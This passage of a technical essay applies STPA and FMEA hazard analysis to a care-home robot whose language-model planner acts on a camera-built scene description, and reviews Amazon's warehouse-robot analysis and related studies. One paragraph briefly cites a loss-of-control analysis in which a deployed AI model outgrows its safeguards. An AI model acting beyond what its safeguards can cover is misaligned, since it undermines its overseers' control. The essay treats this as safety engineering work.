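| Planner | The scene description correctly lists mug 2 as full | The planner calls "turn over mug 2" |
| Feedback | Mug 2 is full of hot tea | The scene description does not list it as full |
| Path to the motors | The planner does not call "turn over mug 2" | The arm receives a command to turn it over |
| Arm and mug | The arm receives no such command | Mug 2 tips over anyway |

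The analysts then look for broad remedies, break each row down into specific causes, and look for remedies again. They have to consider both failures and causes in which nothing failed.

For the second kind, Thomas works backwards through the sensor, using the Mars Polar Lander's false touchdown signal as his example. A working sensor sends that signal when vibration exceeds a threshold, so the engineers can ask what could shake the legs that hard before landing. This is much easier to answer than "what could go wrong with the sensor?", and Thomas's answers include the parachute opening as well as the legs unfolding. He reports that experts on one real project supplied causes of this kind in under 15 minutes.

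Thomas lists 14 applications of the format between 2016 and 2024, in nuclear power, space, aviation, cars and software, and reports that every one uncovered critical scenarios that people had previously overlooked. Many of the 14 are MIT theses or projects in which he took part. The slides also don't compare the results with a second analysis of equal length using the older, looser approach, so they are weak evidence that the format itself made the difference. Thomas acknowledges that the format has more rules and takes longer to teach. For the care-home robot, it is useful for separating the cases that better perception would fix from those it would not.

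### False, missing and outdated reports

The three errors in the dining room all begin in the feedback, but each needs a different constraint.

Mug 2 is full, but the scene description lists it as empty. Working backwards, the analyst finds that a detector working as designed would report "empty" if the image showed no liquid, as happens whenever the camera views an opaque mug from the side. More training images from the same angle are unlikely to help much, so the constraint should use another measurement: *the robot must not tilt a mug over the rack until the wrist sensor shows that it weighs no more than an empty one*. Because mugs differ in weight, the designers would have to set the limit low, and the robot would leave some heavy empty mugs on the table.

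The resident's hand has no entry, and the planner can easily treat a missing entry as meaning that no hand is there. Thomas's list of ways a belief can go wrong includes this kind of default, which stands until feedback replaces it. But a missing entry could mean either that the camera viewed that part of the table and it was clear, or that the teapot was in the way. A suitable constraint is that *the arm must not enter a space unless perception has reported that space as seen and clear*. The area behind the teapot would then count as unseen, and the arm would wait or the camera would move. This constraint doesn't protect a hand in a patterned sleeve that the camera views directly but the detector misses. Perception then falsely reports the space as clear, so protection has to come from something that doesn't use the camera.

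The entry for the hob was true when perception made it, but the planner relies on it twelve minutes later to put down a plastic tray. The carer lit the hob when the entry was seven minutes old. A ten-minute age limit would reject the entry now, but it would have let the planner rely on the entry for three minutes after it became false. To be safe whatever the carer does, the limit must be shorter than the time a hob takes to become dangerous after someone turns the knob, which is probably well under a minute. The planner may also have chosen its whole sequence of skill calls at the start of the job, when a check would be too early. The constraint is therefore that *the robot must not put anything on the hob unless it has observed the hob to be off and cold within the last few seconds before it lets go*. This robot cannot tell whether the hob is cold because it has no temperature sensor, so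 it must either get one or keep trays off the hob altogether.

### When the report is right

Suppose the camera does detect the tea and the scene description lists mug 2 as half full, but the planner still turns the mug over. For a controller that acts wrongly on a correct input, Thomas suggests checking its responsibilities, its decision rules, its beliefs, how it interprets inputs, its current mode, and any other inputs it has received. Several of these apply to a language planner. The instruction to clear the table may outweigh the entry for one mug. The planner may confuse mug 2 with mug 3, or it may give more weight to a carer's remark that everyone has finished. Engineers can't tell which of these happened by inspecting the network, so each remains a hypothesis to test by varying the prompt.

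Better perception would not prevent this spill. *ResponsibleRobotBench* (2025), a benchmark for robots that use a multimodal model to plan tasks, likewise scores cases where the robot acted unsafely after the model had recognised the hazard separately from cases where the model missed it.

The skill that turns mugs over must refuse any mug whose current entry is not "empty". Ordinary software should enforce this rule rather than a line in the prompt, because a planner that misreads an entry may misread the instruction too. Doshi, Kang and Hong (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, propose similar rules for language-model agents in business software. They apply STPA to the agent's workflow, then turn the resulting requirements into formal limits on where data may flow and in what order the agent may call its tools. A rule about order would also suit the robot, such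 as requiring "weigh mug" before "turn over mug". This would cover the case of a false "empty", which the refusal rule cannot catch because it relies on the same scene description as the planner.

In the last route, all the planner's beliefs are correct. Mug 3 is empty, and the planner calls "turn over mug 3", but the arm turns over mug 2. A resident may have moved the mugs after the call and the skill still went to the stored position, or the tracking software may have swapped the two labels while the arm blocked the view. In Thomas's form this belongs in the third row, since the planner never gave the dangerous command but the arm received it. The constraint applies to the skill. *Before it closes the gripper, the skill must confirm that the object in front of it is the one the planner chose, and stop if it can't tell.* It should also report which mug it handled. Otherwise the planner will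 record mug 3 as racked and mug 2 as still on the table, and its next command will be based on a wrong belief.

It is easy to neglect cases where a sound command is not carried out properly, and there can be many of them. Crombie and Byrne (2023), in *Application of STPA to the Mission Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, analysed software that searches managers' weekly reports for risks shared by several customers. They listed 86 such scenarios and 69 that could lead to unsafe commands. The ratio is not very reliable, because they wrote exactly three scenarios per control structure for part of the list, and their breakdown of the 69 adds up to 83.

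### Amazon's warehouse robot

Universities have produced several STPAs of robots. Adriaensen, Costantino and colleagues (2021) analysed a heavy-load arm and gripper on a mobile base, a machine built much like the care-home robot. *Applying STPA on Mixed Fleet Factory Scenarios*, by Berger, Buysse and colleagues, covers mobile robots in a factory. The fullest public industrial case appears to be *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*, which Gianpiero Negri, who heads a robotics safety centre at Amazon Robotics, presented at an MIT workshop in March 2026.

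Negri's robot carries shelves and goods between storage and picking stations at up to 2 metres per second, in aisles shared with people. A neural network merges data from a laser scanner and a depth camera into a "world state", which a path planner and a motion controller use. The robot has no language planner. Before Negri's changes, its safety logic had two settings, normal driving and emergency stop.

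Negri lists nine unsafe control actions. In the first three, the controller doesn't give the stop command, gives it too late, or holds it when nobody is there. In the fourth, the robot starts moving again while a person is still 0.8 metres away. In the fifth and sixth, it doesn't slow down near people, or slows too little. In the seventh, the path planner doesn't reroute a robot whose outdated map leads it into a restricted zone. In the last two, the perception system sends an update based on a wrong position, or a confident but wrong classification of an unfamiliar scene.

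He then gives a selection of nine causal scenarios, his term for loss scenarios:

| What happens | Figures | Unsafe control action that it explains |
|---|---|---|
| A passing robot blocks the scanner and a person steps into the blind spot | 67 milliseconds | No stop |
| Workers wear yellow vests, a mismatch with the training data | None | No stop; wrong classification |
| The scanner's signal weakens and accuracy falls without an alarm | Signal-to-noise ratio from 35 to 18 decibels | No stop; wrong classification |
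| The warehouse lighting changes colour | Accuracy from 98.2% to 91.7% in three months | No stop; wrong classification |
| More robots share the system than its designers planned for | 50 instead of 20; delay from 22 to 180 milliseconds | Late stop |
| The scene is crowded | 15 people and 8 robots; delay of 116 milliseconds | Late stop |
| Radio interference blocks an emergency stop | 2.4 gigahertz band | No reroute |
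| Someone moves a stack of pallets and the robot misjudges its position | Error above 0.2 metres | Update from a wrong position |
| The motion sensor drifts and conflicts with the scanner | 0.8 degrees per second over four hours | Update from a wrong position |

The slides give no source for these figures, so they may be illustrations rather than measurements, but they still help show what each scenario would mean. The blind spot lasts for two sweeps of the scanner, during which a robot at full speed travels about 13 centimetres. The change in lighting raises the error rate from 1.8% to 8.3%, even though every part of the robot works. In the crowded scene, too, each component stays within its specification, and only the total delay is too long. An engineer who examined the parts one at a time would find nothing wrong with them.

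From the analysis Negri derives eight requirements:

| Requirement | Test for passing |
|---|---|
| 1. Stop within 100 milliseconds of detecting a person inside the braking distance | 95% of stops within 100 milliseconds, all within 150 |
| 2. Detect hazards in all the conditions the robot is meant for | 98% of 50,000 scenarios |
| 3. Slow to 0.5 metres per second within 2 seconds if inputs are unfamiliar, drifting or degraded | Every injected fault |
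| 4. Keep detecting people when one type of sensor fails | 99% of such failures |
| 5. Intervene effectively and add no new hazards | 95% successful, under 2% new hazards |
| 6. Acknowledge safety commands within 10 milliseconds, or resend up to three times | All delivered within 50 milliseconds |
| 7. Keep the position estimate in step with reality | 99% of errors under 0.2 metres |
| 8. Show the operator live safety figures and investigate a decline of more than 5% within 24 hours | All events documented |

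To meet them, he proposes a Runtime Safety Supervisor, a new controller between the human operator and the robot's navigation. One part monitors for unfamiliar inputs, drift, delay and failing sensors. A second chooses a response, such as a mode change, a lower speed or an emergency stop. A third simulates the robot's future behavior to estimate the risk. The supervisor also replaces a radio link that could lose commands unnoticed with one that confirms delivery.

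### Problems in the Amazon analysis

The second requirement is the weakest. A robot that detects the hazard in 98% of 50,000 scenarios passes, even though it misses the hazard in 1,000. The requirement also doesn't restrict how the misses are distributed, so all 1,000 could involve workers in yellow vests. It follows from modelling perception as a source of commands, as Negri does in his last two unsafe control actions. If he had treated the world state as feedback, the constraint would have applied to the motion controller. For example, the controller might have to keep the robot slow enough to stop within the distance that a separate sensor shows to be clear.

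The first requirement allows a stop to take 150 milliseconds, the same delay that is too late under the second unsafe control action. The requirement measures time from when the robot detects the person, whereas the unsafe control action refers to the delay of the AI software, so the two may not conflict. But then the requirement places no limit on slow detection, which is the problem in the scenarios with 50 robots and with the crowd.

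Some links between the tables are inconsistent. Negri writes that the delay in the crowded scene violates the constraint about restricted zones, but a late stop near people concerns the constraint about keeping a braking distance from them. One table links the two perception errors to contact with a worker, while another links them to restricted zones or a robot that can't move. The lost emergency stop is listed as a cause of a missing reroute command, but in Thomas's form it would belong to the stop command, in the row where the controller acts correctly and the command gets lost on the way. Engineers use these links to look up which constraints are affected when they change a part, so someone who relaxed the delay budget would look up the wrong constraint.

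A gap in the pairing of requirements with unsafe control actions matters more for a language planner. Negri names only the eighth requirement for the outdated map, and it gives the operator live figures and allows a day for an investigation. The robot could be in the restricted zone long before the investigation ends. Of all the scenarios on his slides, the outdated map is most like the 12-minute-old hob entry.

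The analysis still has value despite these slips, and STPA is evidently hard to do well. In *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, Thomas and Young (2026) describe their audit of a government-funded STPA that disappointed its sponsor even though the team was very talented.

The supervisor needs its own analysis. Hong and colleagues explain that designers should repeat STPA on the changed structure when a loss scenario leads them to add a controller. Negri's slides list no unsafe control actions for the supervisor, although it could stop a robot in another's path, or fail to slow one because its monitor did not recognise the drift. His fifth requirement is also inconsistent, because its wording forbids new hazards but its pass mark allows a few.

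According to the slides, the new design satisfies all eight requirements, while the original robot met two of them, the stopping time and the 98% detection rate. In March 2026 the STPA, the design and the simulation were still under way, and Amazon had not yet scheduled a 30-day pilot with ten robots or a six-month trial with 120. The supervisor's benefit is therefore a claim about the design, though a plausible one for drift and lost commands, against which the original robot had no protection.

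### What a language planner would add

A language planner would sit above the path planner in Amazon's control structure, and it would add scenarios missing from Negri's list. All nine of his scenarios concern sensing, timing or communication. None involves a controller that misreads or overrides a correct world state, which is a real possibility once a language model makes the decisions.

Most of Negri's delays are fractions of a second, whereas a planner partway through a fixed sequence of skill calls can act on a belief that is minutes old. The planner also depends on more kinds of belief. The warehouse robot mainly has to track where people and things are, while the care-home robot also has to track whether a mug is full and a hob is hot.

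The supervisor's remedies, slowing down and stopping, would also need rethinking. They usually make a warehouse robot safer, but tilting a full mug slowly still spills the tea, and an emergency stop halfway through leaves the tea pouring. If the robot has failed to switch off an unattended hob, stopping leaves it on. For each skill, the designers would have to work out a safe way to break off, such as setting the mug upright before the arm stops.

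### Extensions of STPA for learned components

The scenarios so far don't explain why the detector reports an opaque mug as empty. Some researchers want STPA to cover how such a detector was trained. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveys 31 papers that apply STPA to systems with learned parts, most often self-driving vehicles. According to its table, only two model the development of the system as well as its operation. None models the inside of the learned component, which stays a single box in the diagram.

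Their method, DeepSTPA, adds a loop to the control structure for each stage of development, from preparing data to deployment, with the developers as controllers. It also divides the network into its layers. Qi and colleagues tried it on an emergency braking system for cars that uses a network trained by trial and error to decide when to brake. The standard analysis identifies that the network may fail to give the brake signal. DeepSTPA also identifies mistakes by the developers, such as a reward that leaves out one of the goals, and flaws in the layers, such as a filter so coarse that it loses detail.

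The DeepSTPA paper judges its method more comprehensive than STPA, but slower and more difficult. The comparison is a table of the paper's own ratings ("partially" for STPA, "comprehensively" for DeepSTPA), without a count of hazards or an independent team. DeepSTPA also uses a larger diagram, which is bound to produce more entries. The requirements at the end are mostly standard good practice, such as more varied training data, and an experienced developer would probably have thought of them without STPA.

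The developer loops are the more useful half for the care-home robot. An analyst can use them to write "the developers train the detector without side views of full, opaque mugs" as an unsafe control action with its own constraint. They could also cover changes after delivery, such as when the maker replaces the language model with a newer one and keeps the old safeguards. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) includes a hazard of this kind in an STPA of advanced AI models. In that hazard, the safeguards no longer match what the deployed model can do. The constraint is that the system must detect the mismatch, then either upgrade the safeguards or restrict the model to what they can cover. The analysis by layers is less practical, since a robot maker that buys its planner from another company usually can't examine the layers.

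Senczyszyn and colleagues use RL-STPA to look for loss scenarios by experiment. In one test, their simulated drone had to fly round a tree. It succeeded in all 20 runs without wind, in 95% of runs in winds of 4.5 metres per second, in 55% at 9 and in 40% at 18. With three trees and no wind, it succeeded in 90% of runs.

Even in the 20 successful runs, the drone came closer to the tree than the 0.25 metres its designers had set as the minimum. Senczyszyn and colleagues note this but still conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 metres per second, around obstacles like the one in training. That conclusion contradicts their own list of hazards, where breaking the minimum separation comes first. Twenty runs is also a small sample. A drone that crashed in one flight out of ten would complete 20 flights without a crash about 12% of the time.

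They then added wind to the training and a penalty for flying too close, but did not report whether either helped. The published tests vary only the wind and the obstacles, so the paper gives no results for the sensor disturbances in the method, which most resemble a false, missing or outdated scene description.

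## Failure modes of the scene description, field by field

After the STPA, the analyst uses FMEA to list the failure modes of every field in the scene description, including fields no one suspects of failing.

Engineers have to adapt FMEA before they can apply it to the fields of a scene description. The German car industry association VDA (2025) notes that engineers still typically analyse software risks with methods designed mainly for hardware, and that even the latest version of FMEA has methodological limitations. Hardware engineers know from experience that a valve can stick open, stick shut or leak, but engineers have no established list of failure modes for an entry such as "mug 2: empty".

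### Guidewords for perception

One way to produce the list comes from the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry. Analysts apply a fixed set of guidewords, such as "more", "less" and "reverse", to the flow in a pipe to prompt ideas about what could go wrong. Molloy and McDermid (2022) adapted these guidewords to self-driving cars in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*. They consider STPA useful for the vehicle as a whole, but prefer a flow-based method for perception, which processes information and passes it on.

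They began with eleven standard guidewords. They dropped "before" and "after", because the order in which perception finds objects makes no difference once the objects are in the car's model of the world, and they added "intermittent". Nine of the resulting ten fit into five groups:

| Failure mode | Guidewords | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | No; less; part of | Trees and other people hide some of the pedestrians at a crossing |
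| Invented | More; as well as | A Tesla's screen shows a cloud formation as a crossing truck |
| Wrong | Other than; reverse | A Tesla's software classifies the moon as an amber traffic light |
| Late | Late | An Uber test car identifies a woman as a pedestrian 1.2 seconds before hitting her |
| Unstable | Intermittent | The same car's software keeps changing its classification of her |

The tenth guideword, "early", covers an object that perception identifies sooner than necessary, which may trigger a needless reaction. Molloy and McDermid acknowledge that several guidewords overlap and may, with experience, reduce to false positives and false negatives.

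Molloy and McDermid's guidewords don't cover two failure modes that matter to a language planner. Perception may swap the labels of two mugs, or it may assign a high confidence value to a wrong entry. Molloy and McDermid discuss overconfidence as a weakness of learned models, but their guidewords apply to what perception detects in the scene, not to the confidence values it assigns.

The guidewords have been tried on a lane-keeping camera and on a radar that keeps a car's distance from the car ahead. In the radar's table, a distance reading that is too long brings the car too close to the one ahead, while a reading that is too short leaves a gap that another driver can cut into. The direction of an error also matters for the mugs, so "full mug listed as empty" and "empty mug listed as full" need separate rows.

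Molloy and McDermid's tables are weak on causes. "Incorrect interpretation of camera data" appears in nearly every row for the camera, and it is too vague to suggest a remedy. They expect the objection that competent designers would catch these problems anyway, and reply that the malfunctions of cars already on the road show otherwise. That reply is fair, but it doesn't show that a team using the guidewords would have caught the problems.

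### The eight fields

For the care-home robot, the items of the FMEA are the existence of an object, its identity, position, state and relations, the people present, and the confidence value and time stamp of each entry. Most of the failure modes apply to most of the fields:

| Field | Missing | Invented | Wrong | Swapped | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | A glass on the table has no entry | A reflection in the teapot has an entry as a mug | Does not apply | Does not apply | A mug still has an entry after a carer took it away |
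| Identity | A mug has no lasting label | One mug has two labels | A sugar bowl has the label "mug 4" | Mugs 2 and 3 exchange labels | A fresh cup inherits the label of the mug it replaced |
| Position | An entry has no coordinates | Perception guesses coordinates for a mug behind the teapot | A mug stands 4 cm from its listed position | Two mugs have each other's coordinates | A resident has moved the mug since the last image |
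| State | The fill level is blank | Perception reports "empty" without a view into the mug | A full mug has the entry "empty" | Mug 3 has mug 2's fill level | A carer has lit the hob since the last image |
| Relation | A resident is holding a mug, but no entry links the two | A spoon beside the mug has the entry "in mug" | A tray on the hob has the entry "on counter" | "Cup on plate" becomes "plate on cup" | A mug has left the rack but keeps the entry "in rack" |
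| Person | A hand has no entry | A coat over a chair has an entry as a person | A resident has the entry "carer" | A hand has a link to the wrong resident | A resident has sat down since the last image |
| Confidence | An entry has no value | The software fills in 1.0 by default | Entries with the value 0.93 are right only 60% of the time | The value for finding the mug serves as the value for its fill level | The value stays at 0.97 while the entry ages |
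| Time stamp | An entry has no time | The software stamps an entry that no image supports | The clock is five minutes fast | The counter's time stands beside the hob | The stamp gives the time of sending, not of the image |

In the confidence row, the "wrong value" failure is overconfidence. Confidence that is too low makes the robot hesitate over mugs it could safely clear.

The identity field deserves more attention than it usually gets, because other information depends on it. Uber's software discarded the history of the woman's movement each time it reclassified her, so it predicted her path badly. Suppose a carer has told the care-home robot that a resident is still drinking from mug 2. If perception loses track of that mug and then lists it as mug 5, the planner no longer has anything linking the remark to the mug, so the remark has no effect even if the position and time stamp are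 correct.

A classifier fills the state field by choosing one of several classes. The classes "empty", "half full" and "full" can be confused in six ways. Only two of these, "half full" or "full" reported as "empty", would make the planner turn over a mug with tea in it. Adding a fourth class, "unknown", would raise the number of possible confusions to twelve, but it would also give perception an alternative to guessing. Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues report in *Introducing The ML FMEA* that Salay and co-workers applied an FMEA to a classifier in 2019 and tried it on a case from automated driving.

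### A worksheet for clearing the table

The analyst has to specify the instruction and the scene before filling in the worksheet, because the effects of a failure depend on both. Molloy and McDermid do this by writing a short scenario for each analysis, with its goal, starting conditions and actors, and by recording the consequences separately for motorways, main roads and towns. Changing the instruction from "clear the table" to "bring everyone more tea" would require new entries for the effects, although most of the causes would stay the same.

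The analyst then takes one field and assumes that one failure mode has occurred and that the rest of the description is correct. The immediate effect is the change in the planner's input. The effect on the plan is the skill call the planner would make with that input, which is a prediction until engineers test the planner. The effect on people is what would happen to them if the robot carried out that call in the real room. Finally, the analyst lists the causes of the error and anything in the present design that would detect it.

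| Field and failure mode | Cause | Immediate effect | Effect on the plan | Effect on people | Existing detection | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence, missing: a glass | Clear glass gives a poor depth reading | The space appears free | The arm wipes through it | Cuts from broken glass | None before contact | |
| Existence, invented: a mug | Reflection in the teapot | The list has one mug too many | The arm reaches for nothing | None, unless the arm knocks the teapot | The gripper closes on nothing and the skill reports failure | |
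| Identity, swapped: mugs 2 and 3 | The arm blocks the view while a resident moves them | Each mug has the other's history | The planner chooses the empty mug and the arm turns over the full one | Scald | None | |
| Position, wrong: mug 2 | Poor depth reading at a shiny rim | The mug appears 4 cm to the left | The gripper knocks the mug | Scald | Wrist sensor, after contact | |
| State, wrong: mug 2 "empty" | Opaque side hides the tea | The mug appears ready for the rack | The robot turns it over | Scald | Wrist sensor measures the weight, but nothing uses the reading | |
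| State, late: hob "off" | The camera last viewed the hob 12 minutes ago | The hob appears to be a free surface | The robot puts a plastic tray on it | Smoke, burns | The time stamp shows the age, but no rule uses it | |
| Relation, missing: resident holds a mug | The mug hides the fingers | The mug appears to be free | The robot pulls it away | Scald, strained fingers | Wrist sensor, after the grasp | |
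| Person, missing: a hand | The teapot hides the hand | The path appears clear | The arm goes straight to the mug | Bruise or crushed finger | None before contact; the force limit caps the push | |
| Person, invented: a coat | Its outline resembles a seated person | Someone appears to be in the way | The robot waits | None at once; carers may get used to overriding it | A carer notices the delay | |
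| Confidence, too high: mug 2 | Few opaque mugs in the training images | The wrong entry looks reliable | The planner does not ask for another view | As for the wrong entry | None | |
| Time stamp, wrong: hob | The software stamps old entries again when it sends them | A 12-minute-old entry appears fresh | A check on age lets the tray go ahead | Smoke, burns | None | |

The last column is for the ratings, which many teams multiply into a single number. It is blank because nobody has published how often these failures occur in a robot like this.

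Even without ratings, the detection column shows that in four of the eleven rows, the robot does not detect the error until it has touched the glass, the mug or the person. In three others, it has no way to detect the error. The two rows where the error is discovered without putting anyone at risk both concern invented objects, which are among the least dangerous errors in the worksheet.

The two remaining rows are probably the easiest to improve, because the robot already has the readings that a weighing rule and an age limit would need. The designers would still have to check any new rule with the same worksheet. The last row shows that an age limit is useless if the software renews the time stamp whenever it resends an entry.

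### Causes in the camera and the training data

The worksheet's causes can be analysed in more detail, starting with the hardware. In *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, Ceccarelli and Secci (2020) applied FMEA to a car's front camera. They divided it into the lens, the body, the colour filter, the image sensor and the processor that produces the final picture, and listed 26 failures, from condensation and dirt to dead pixels. They then simulated many of these failures in road images and ran six object detectors on the results. Some failures were dangerous for detection and others almost negligible.

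In their table, each failure leads to one of two effects, "no image" or "altered image". Software can easily detect a missing image, but perception may process an altered one as if it were normal, and 24 of the 26 failures can produce an altered image. Sand and ice are unlikely in a dining room, but steam from the tea could fog the lens and low sun through a window could cause flare.

Ceccarelli and Secci could not credibly rate the risk of individual failures because they had no reference data. Robot makers are likely to have the same problem with the scene description, for which even less data exists.

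A team that analysed only camera faults would leave out the unseen tea, the hidden hand and the outdated hob entry. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* warns of a related mistake in the car industry. Teams often exclude an AI component from further safety evaluation when a fault analysis finds that it needs no special safety measures, although it may still cause harm while working as designed. An FMEA of the scene description avoids this mistake only if its cause column can also include causes that involve no fault.

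Other causes arise while the detector is being developed. Schmitt and colleagues, from the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics and the testing company TÜV Rheinland, therefore apply FMEA to the development process instead of the finished model. They divide the process into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback after deployment, and offer a template with failure modes and remedies for each. In the first step, for example, a team may request too little data, set the wrong priorities, or ask so late that the data is out of date when training begins.

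For the care-home detector, an entry under the first step could be that nobody requested side views of full, opaque mugs. The template's remedy is to involve people who know the setting, and a carer would probably have pointed out that residents' mugs come in all shapes. The developer loops that DeepSTPA adds to a control structure expose the same gap, but they require more diagramming.

The effects listed in the template's early steps mostly end at a "biased or incorrect" model, so an analyst can't tell from them whether a gap in the data leads to a scald or to an uncleared table. Some remedies also don't match their failure modes. For delays in bringing in data, the template recommends checking the data's integrity and completeness, which would not make it arrive sooner. Schmitt and colleagues acknowledge that machine-learning experts already know most of the remedies. The template is useful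 because it makes a team go through them before training, whereas developers often apply them only after the model performs badly.

### Whether learned components fail in their own way

Engineers disagree about whether the detector needs a special kind of FMEA. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, argued that it does not need special failure modes. They accepted that learned components have their own types of fault, such as an unsuitable network structure or a flawed training set, but reasoned that these faults can only raise the error rate, and that the result is always an incorrect output for some input. Ordinary software mostly fails in the same way, so they concluded that the existing advice on failure analysis applies.

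The worksheet supports them in one respect, since "Mug 2 listed as empty" has the same effect on the plan whether a neural network or a programmer's mistake produced it. An engineer could replace the detector with a completely different one without changing the three columns of effects.

Engineers at the car-parts maker Bosch take the opposing view, which focuses on causes. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) point out that the same wrong output can have very different causes, which need different remedies. A network may miss a stop sign because someone has put a specially designed sticker in the scene, or because its training included no signs of that type. Training on manipulated images helps with the sticker, while a monitor for unfamiliar inputs helps with the new sign. They group fourteen such sources of error under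 the open world, the data, the network itself, and the way engineers evaluate it.

Errors of this kind also cluster on particular inputs, which makes an average error rate misleading. Suppose a detector wrongly reports the fill level of 10 mugs in 1,000, an error rate of 1%. If 50 of those 1,000 mugs are tall and opaque, and all ten errors fall on them, the error rate for tall, opaque mugs is 20%. A resident who drinks from the same tall mug every afternoon then faces an error about one afternoon in five, even though the data sheet lists 1%. Salay and his co-authors noted part of this problem in 2017, writing that the measured error rate may differ from the rate in use and that training data may contain too few of the rare cases that matter for safety.

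The two positions are compatible if the worksheet lists causes separately from failure modes. One list of failure modes can cover any detector, but a row for a learned detector should have a separate line for each condition that triggers the error. "Mug 2 listed as empty" would have separate lines for an opaque side, dark tea in a dark mug, and glare from the window. A better camera angle fixes the error caused by the opaque side but may not help with dark tea in a dark mug.

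Abrecht and colleagues doubt that handling wrong outputs directly can ever be enough. That seems too pessimistic for the mug, because weighing it at the wrist would catch a false "empty" under all three conditions. The robot has no comparable measurement for the hand before contact, so the designers have to work through the conditions for the hand one at a time.

A vision-language-action model has no scene-description fields for the analyst to list. In 2017 Salay and colleagues recommended that ISO 26262 not encourage networks that map sensor data directly to steering. Any internal parts of such a network emerge during training and can change arbitrarily when developers retrain it with slightly different data, so an FMEA of those parts might no longer apply after the next update.

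### Errors over time

The worksheet ignores how long each error lasts, but many perception errors last for a fraction of a second. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) adds time to the cause-and-effect model in ISO 21448. If a car's detector misses an obstacle in one image, the car may stop braking for a moment and then brake harder to make up for it. If the detector keeps missing the obstacle, eventually no amount of braking can prevent the collision.

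Czarnecki and Kuwajima define a hazardous error sequence as a series of errors that leads to dangerous behaviour. A hazardous error pattern describes a class of these sequences by the size and timing of their errors, for instance by the total time the detector misses an obstacle during the approach, whether in one long gap or several short ones.

To find the patterns, Czarnecki and Kuwajima start with a dangerous behaviour of the car, such as an interruption in braking, and work backwards through a model of the system to the errors that would produce it. The result can serve as a requirement that limits how often the detector may produce the pattern. They demonstrated the method on automatic speed control.

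Suppose the designers of the care-home robot add a rule that the arm stops as soon as perception reports a hand in its path. The arm moves at 25 cm per second, the camera takes ten images per second, and the hand comes into view when the gripper is 50 cm away. If the arm needs 10 cm to stop, perception has 40 cm of travel, or 16 images, to report the hand. The arm touches the hand only if perception misses it in all 16.

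A teapot that hides the hand in the first image probably hides it in all 16, so the misses are not independent, and the chance of contact is close to the chance that the teapot is in the way. If the misses were independent, with a 10% chance of a miss in each image, all 16 would occur together about once in 10^16 approaches.

The pattern also depends on what the arm does after it stops. If it waits for a carer, one detection is enough. If it moves on whenever the hand disappears from the list, intermittent detection becomes dangerous. When the hand is listed in every second image, the arm advances during the images that miss it and still reaches the hand, but later.

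A planner that chooses all its skill calls from one scene description cannot use later images to correct an error. If the detector is wrong in one image out of 100, the planner starts from a false entry once in 100 readings. Taking the majority result from five images would reduce this to about once in 100,000, but only if the errors are independent. They are not independent when all five images are taken within half a second from the same angle, because every image shows the same opaque side of mug 2. The robot would have to move its camera between images for the vote to help much.

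Beside each failure mode in the worksheet, the analyst can write how long the error has to last before it is dangerous, so this doesn't need another table. The missing hand has to last for 16 images in a row, while the false "empty" only has to be in the one description from which the planner chooses its skill calls.

### Comparisons of STPA and FMEA

Leveson and Thomas claim that STPA finds everything older methods find and more. If they are right, an analyst who has finished an STPA of the robot could skip the FMEA worksheet.

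Much of the support for the claim comes from people close to the method. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) note in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* that earlier comparisons came from STPA's originators or people involved in its development. The paper describes two that favoured STPA. For a Japanese cargo spacecraft, STPA found all the causes that the original analysis had identified, plus others involving software and system integration. For a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over oceans, it produced 19 safety requirements missing from both official analyses.

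Sulaman and colleagues ran their own comparison on a system that warns a driver of a collision and then brakes. Sulaman, at Lund University, had already published an STPA of it. Armin Beer, a testing consultant, then carried out an FMEA from the same documents without reviewing the earlier results. Each took as long as he needed, and they estimated afterwards that the times were about the same. Sulaman matched the two lists and Beer checked the matches:

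| | Hazards in total | Matched in the other list | Not matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 22 | 11 | 11 |
| FMEA | 21 | 13 | 8 |

The two analyses have different numbers of matched hazards because two STPA hazards each correspond to two FMEA entries. A diagram in the paper shows nine unmatched STPA hazards instead of 11, apparently because the 13 matched FMEA entries were subtracted from the 22 STPA hazards.

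Sulaman and colleagues conclude that STPA and FMEA deliver similar results. Both methods found similar types of hazard, mostly software errors and component failures, but each missed a good number of the specific hazards the other found. STPA gave more detailed causes, especially for delayed or lost signals.

The eight unmatched FMEA hazards are evidence against the handbook's claim. One of them, a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking, tied for the highest risk score in the FMEA. Another involved an attacker imitating a sensor. Three of the hazards found only in the STPA were cases of the car braking unnecessarily, which is consistent with STPA's practice of checking for commands that are unsafe when given. Two more were variants of a hazard that Beer had also found, in which the engine keeps driving the car forward, so the totals depend partly on how finely each analyst divided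 the hazards.

The study had only one analyst per method, so the effect of the method can't be separated from that of the person. Sulaman may have missed the manual-braking failure because the analysis used an early version of STPA, published four years before the handbook, and a more careful analyst might have found it. Whatever Beer missed could also be due to the analyst rather than the method. The study therefore gives no reason to rely on either method alone.

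Two other studies do not settle the question because they do not count hazards from both methods. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 30 practitioners from six companies about the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The researchers described FMEA and STPA to the practitioners and asked for their first impressions. The researchers concluded that both methods could give work on these risks a suitable structure but would be hard to fit into the industry's fast pace. Only two of the 30 practitioners were engineers, and the interviews did not concern robots.

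Pissoort, Vanoost and colleagues (2023), in *Case Study Analysis of STPA on an Industrial Cooperative Robot and an Autonomous Mobile Robot*, studied machines much closer to the care-home robot. According to the abstract, they examine STPA critically, list losses and hazards for mobile robots, and give advice on vocabulary. They also note a practical difference between applying STPA to a new design and to an existing one. The abstract mentions no FMEA of the same machines.

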